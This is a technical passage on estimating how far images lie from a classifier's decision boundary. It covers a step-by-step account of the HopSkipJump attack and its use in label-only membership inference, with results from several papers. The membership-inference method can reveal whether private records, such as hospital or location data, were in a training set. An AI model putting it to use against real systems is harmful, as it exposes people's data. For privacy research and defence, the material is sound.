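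The closest evidence is Ford and colleagues' comparison of PGD distances with the level of noise, added in a single step, that causes a 1% error rate. Most results fit the flat-boundary model, under which the two measures would rank images similarly. However, each point in their main plot shows the medians of 50 images, so the plot could look orderly even if the two measures often rank individual images differently.

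Their results suggest that the two measures can rank networks differently. On CIFAR-10, training with noise and training with attacks both increased the tolerated noise level and the PGD distance, but the network trained with noise tolerated more noise, while the network trained with attacks had the larger PGD distance.

### How HopSkipJump measures distance from labels

Less direct evidence comes from privacy research, where testers can often see only a model's predicted labels. Many of them use HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright introduced in 2019. It is a variant of the Boundary Attack from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The Boundary Attack starts at an image with a different label and takes a random walk along the boundary. It rejects steps that bring back the original label and gradually moves closer to the original image, whereas a plain random walk keeps every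 step and is not drawn back toward that image.

HopSkipJump replaces most of this wandering with an estimate of the boundary's direction:

1. Find any image with a different label, for example by adding heavy noise to the original.
2. Bisect the line between that image and the original to find a point almost exactly on the boundary.
3. Add many small random changes to this point, one at a time, and check each label. Average the changes, reversing the sign of those that bring back the original label. The average points roughly perpendicular to the boundary, away from the original image.
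4. Move in that direction, farther into the region with the different label, and return to step 2.

The estimate is the distance from the original image to the last boundary point. Step 4 temporarily moves away from the boundary, but the line back to the original image then meets the boundary closer to the point nearest that image.

HopSkipJump can reduce the distance even when its estimate of the direction is poor. Suppose it starts where a typical walk in the worked example crosses the boundary, 20.5 from the image. A direction estimated from 100 labels is typically about 82 degrees from the perpendicular, compared with about 89 degrees for a random direction. But if the attack moves 20.5 in the estimated direction and then bisects back towards the image, the distance falls to about 2.3. Further rounds reduce it more slowly.

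### Membership inference

Membership inference means guessing whether an input was in a network's training data. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) guess that an input was in the training data if its estimated boundary distance exceeds a threshold. They reason that a network is usually more confident about its training data, and that more confidence should mean a larger distance. They choose the threshold using a substitute network they train themselves, and give misclassified inputs a distance of zero.

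This task tests the order of the distances, not their size. If a method overestimated every distance by a factor of 82, multiplying the threshold by 82 would give the same guesses.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared three distance measures on a network trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images: HopSkipJump, the Carlini–Wagner attack with full access to the network, and the network's accuracy on noisy copies of each image. The noisy copies were generated independently at a single noise level, so they did not form a random walk.

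HopSkipJump with about 2,500 queries matched the Carlini–Wagner attack with about 2,000. Adding noise was the most accurate label-only method below 300 queries, but HopSkipJump overtook it with more queries. A few hundred noisy copies can therefore rank images usefully when HopSkipJump has too few queries to find a small change that alters the label.

The table gives the accuracy of their guesses on other datasets, where random guessing would score 50%. The baseline labels every misclassified input as outside the training data and every correctly classified one as inside it. The last column is for an attack that uses the network's confidence scores. The noise tests used 10,000 queries per input and flipped values at random where the data were binary.

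| Dataset | Distance measure | Baseline | With distance measure | With confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (images) | HopSkipJump | 83.5% | 88.0% | 88.1% |
| MNIST (images) | HopSkipJump | 53.2% | 57.8% | 55.7% |
| Texas (hospital records) | Noise | 73.9% | 80.3% | 84.0% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | Noise | 67.1% | 87.4% | 86.1% |
| Location (places visited) | Noise | 72.1% | 89.2% | 92.6% |
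| Adult (census records) | Noise | 58.7% | 58.7% | 59.9% |

The two distance measures were tested on different data, so the table can't show which ranks inputs better. It does show that much of the accuracy comes from the baseline rather than from measuring distances. HopSkipJump added only 4.5 percentage points to the baseline on CIFAR-100, and noise added nothing on the Adult data.

*OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) reports the best precision of both methods on the same CIFAR-10 network. Precision is the share of a method's "member" guesses that were right, and the best was chosen among thresholds that found more than 1% of the members. Noise reached 61.3% with about 700 queries, and HopSkipJump reached 64.5% with about 6,000. The difference could be chance if the thresholds picked out few images. With 88 images, for example, each figure would have a standard error of about five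 points.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues used independent noisy copies in their noise method. Peng and colleagues attribute the method to them but describe it as adding Gaussian noise until the label changes, which sounds like a random walk.

### Counting iterations instead of measuring distance

*Privacy Leaks by Adversaries* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the number of iterations an attack takes instead of the distance it finds. This is similar to using a random walk's crossing time instead of its displacement. The paper measures success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

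With HopSkipJump, the iteration count and the distance performed almost equally well as scores. Across four networks and three image datasets, the AUROC for iterations was between 0.007 lower and 0.028 higher than for distance. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, it was 0.731 for iterations and 0.728 for distance. HopSkipJump starts from an image with a different label, so its iteration count measures how long it takes to get a good enough result, not when it first crosses the boundary.

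Xue and colleagues show the relation between distance and iterations for only one attack, SimBA, in a scatter plot without a correlation coefficient. SimBA, which has access to the network's scores, tries fixed-length steps in perpendicular directions and keeps those that lower the probability of the correct label. In the version that Xue, Sun and colleagues published in 2026, the distance axis is marked from 0.2 to 0.8 and the iteration axis from 0 to 300.

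This plot may not compare two independent measurements. If the plotted distance is the length of SimBA's own change, it depends directly on the number of accepted steps. Each step was 0.05 long, so m accepted steps produce a change of length 0.05√m. A change of 0.2 takes 16 accepted steps, and one of 0.8 takes 256. SimBA also stopped after at most 300 iterations, so images that reached that limit would tie.

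### Repeated runs that give different distances

HopSkipJump's distances can also change from run to run, because each run starts from a random image. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (Xu, 2023) ran HopSkipJump ten times on each of 200 images per dataset, and counted an image as unstable if the standard deviation of its ten distances was more than a tenth of their average. 64 of the 200 CIFAR-10 images and 118 of the 200 CIFAR-100 images were unstable.

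Nearly all of the unstable images had runs that ended in different classes. Among images whose ten runs all ended in the same class, only 1 of 93 from CIFAR-10 and 1 of 38 from CIFAR-100 was unstable. The starting image therefore seems to determine which part of the boundary the search reaches, and later steps don't take it to a nearer part.

At the threshold for instability, one HopSkipJump run per image would still rank images at 0.25 and 0.30 correctly about 90% of the time, if the errors were Gaussian. Matching that with 400-step walks would take about 77 walks per image, or nearly 29,000 label checks. HopSkipJump therefore needs fewer label checks than a plain walk to rank these two images, though not necessarily fewer than single doses of noise.

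To fix this, Xu starts a search from an image of each other class, drops the less promising searches along the way, and keeps the shortest distance found. In a comparison on 200 images, ordinary HopSkipJump gave a distance more than 10% above the shortest known for 93 images, compared with one image for the new version.

### Why membership accuracy is indirect evidence

Xu's improvement to the distances raised the AUROC of membership inference only from 0.629 to 0.638 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.672 to 0.681 on CIFAR-100. If correcting large errors in nearly half the distances changes the result so little, similar membership-inference accuracy is weak evidence that two methods give similar distances.

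Similar performance at membership inference is weak evidence that the two methods rank inputs in a similar order. Suppose two scores each have an AUROC of 0.70 on equal numbers of members and non-members, with Gaussian scores in each group. If the scores are related only through membership, their correlation is only about 0.12. A random walk and an attack could therefore be equally good at membership inference while ranking most images differently.

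Misclassified inputs make the agreement look better than it is, because every method gives them a distance of zero. When Xu tested only correctly classified images, HopSkipJump's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.698 to 0.629.

Methods that don't measure distance can also identify training images well. In the comparison by Peng and colleagues, one method checked whether slightly shifted or rotated copies of an image kept its label. It outperformed HopSkipJump, with a precision of 69.2% using about ten queries. Even among the 4.4% of images farthest from the boundary by HopSkipJump's estimate, 39% were not in the training set. Some images are easier to classify whether or not the network trained on them.

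Members of the training set may not be farther from the boundary than non-members. In *XposedMIA*, Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026) estimate distances from the explanations that some services return with a prediction, and found that non-members sometimes had larger distances. They suggest this could be due to the boundary's shape, differences in difficulty between the two groups, or the way the explanation approximates the network. Their method uses a small set of inputs with known membership to decide whether a large distance indicates membership or non-membership, so it could identify members well even if its distances ranked the inputs in reverse order.
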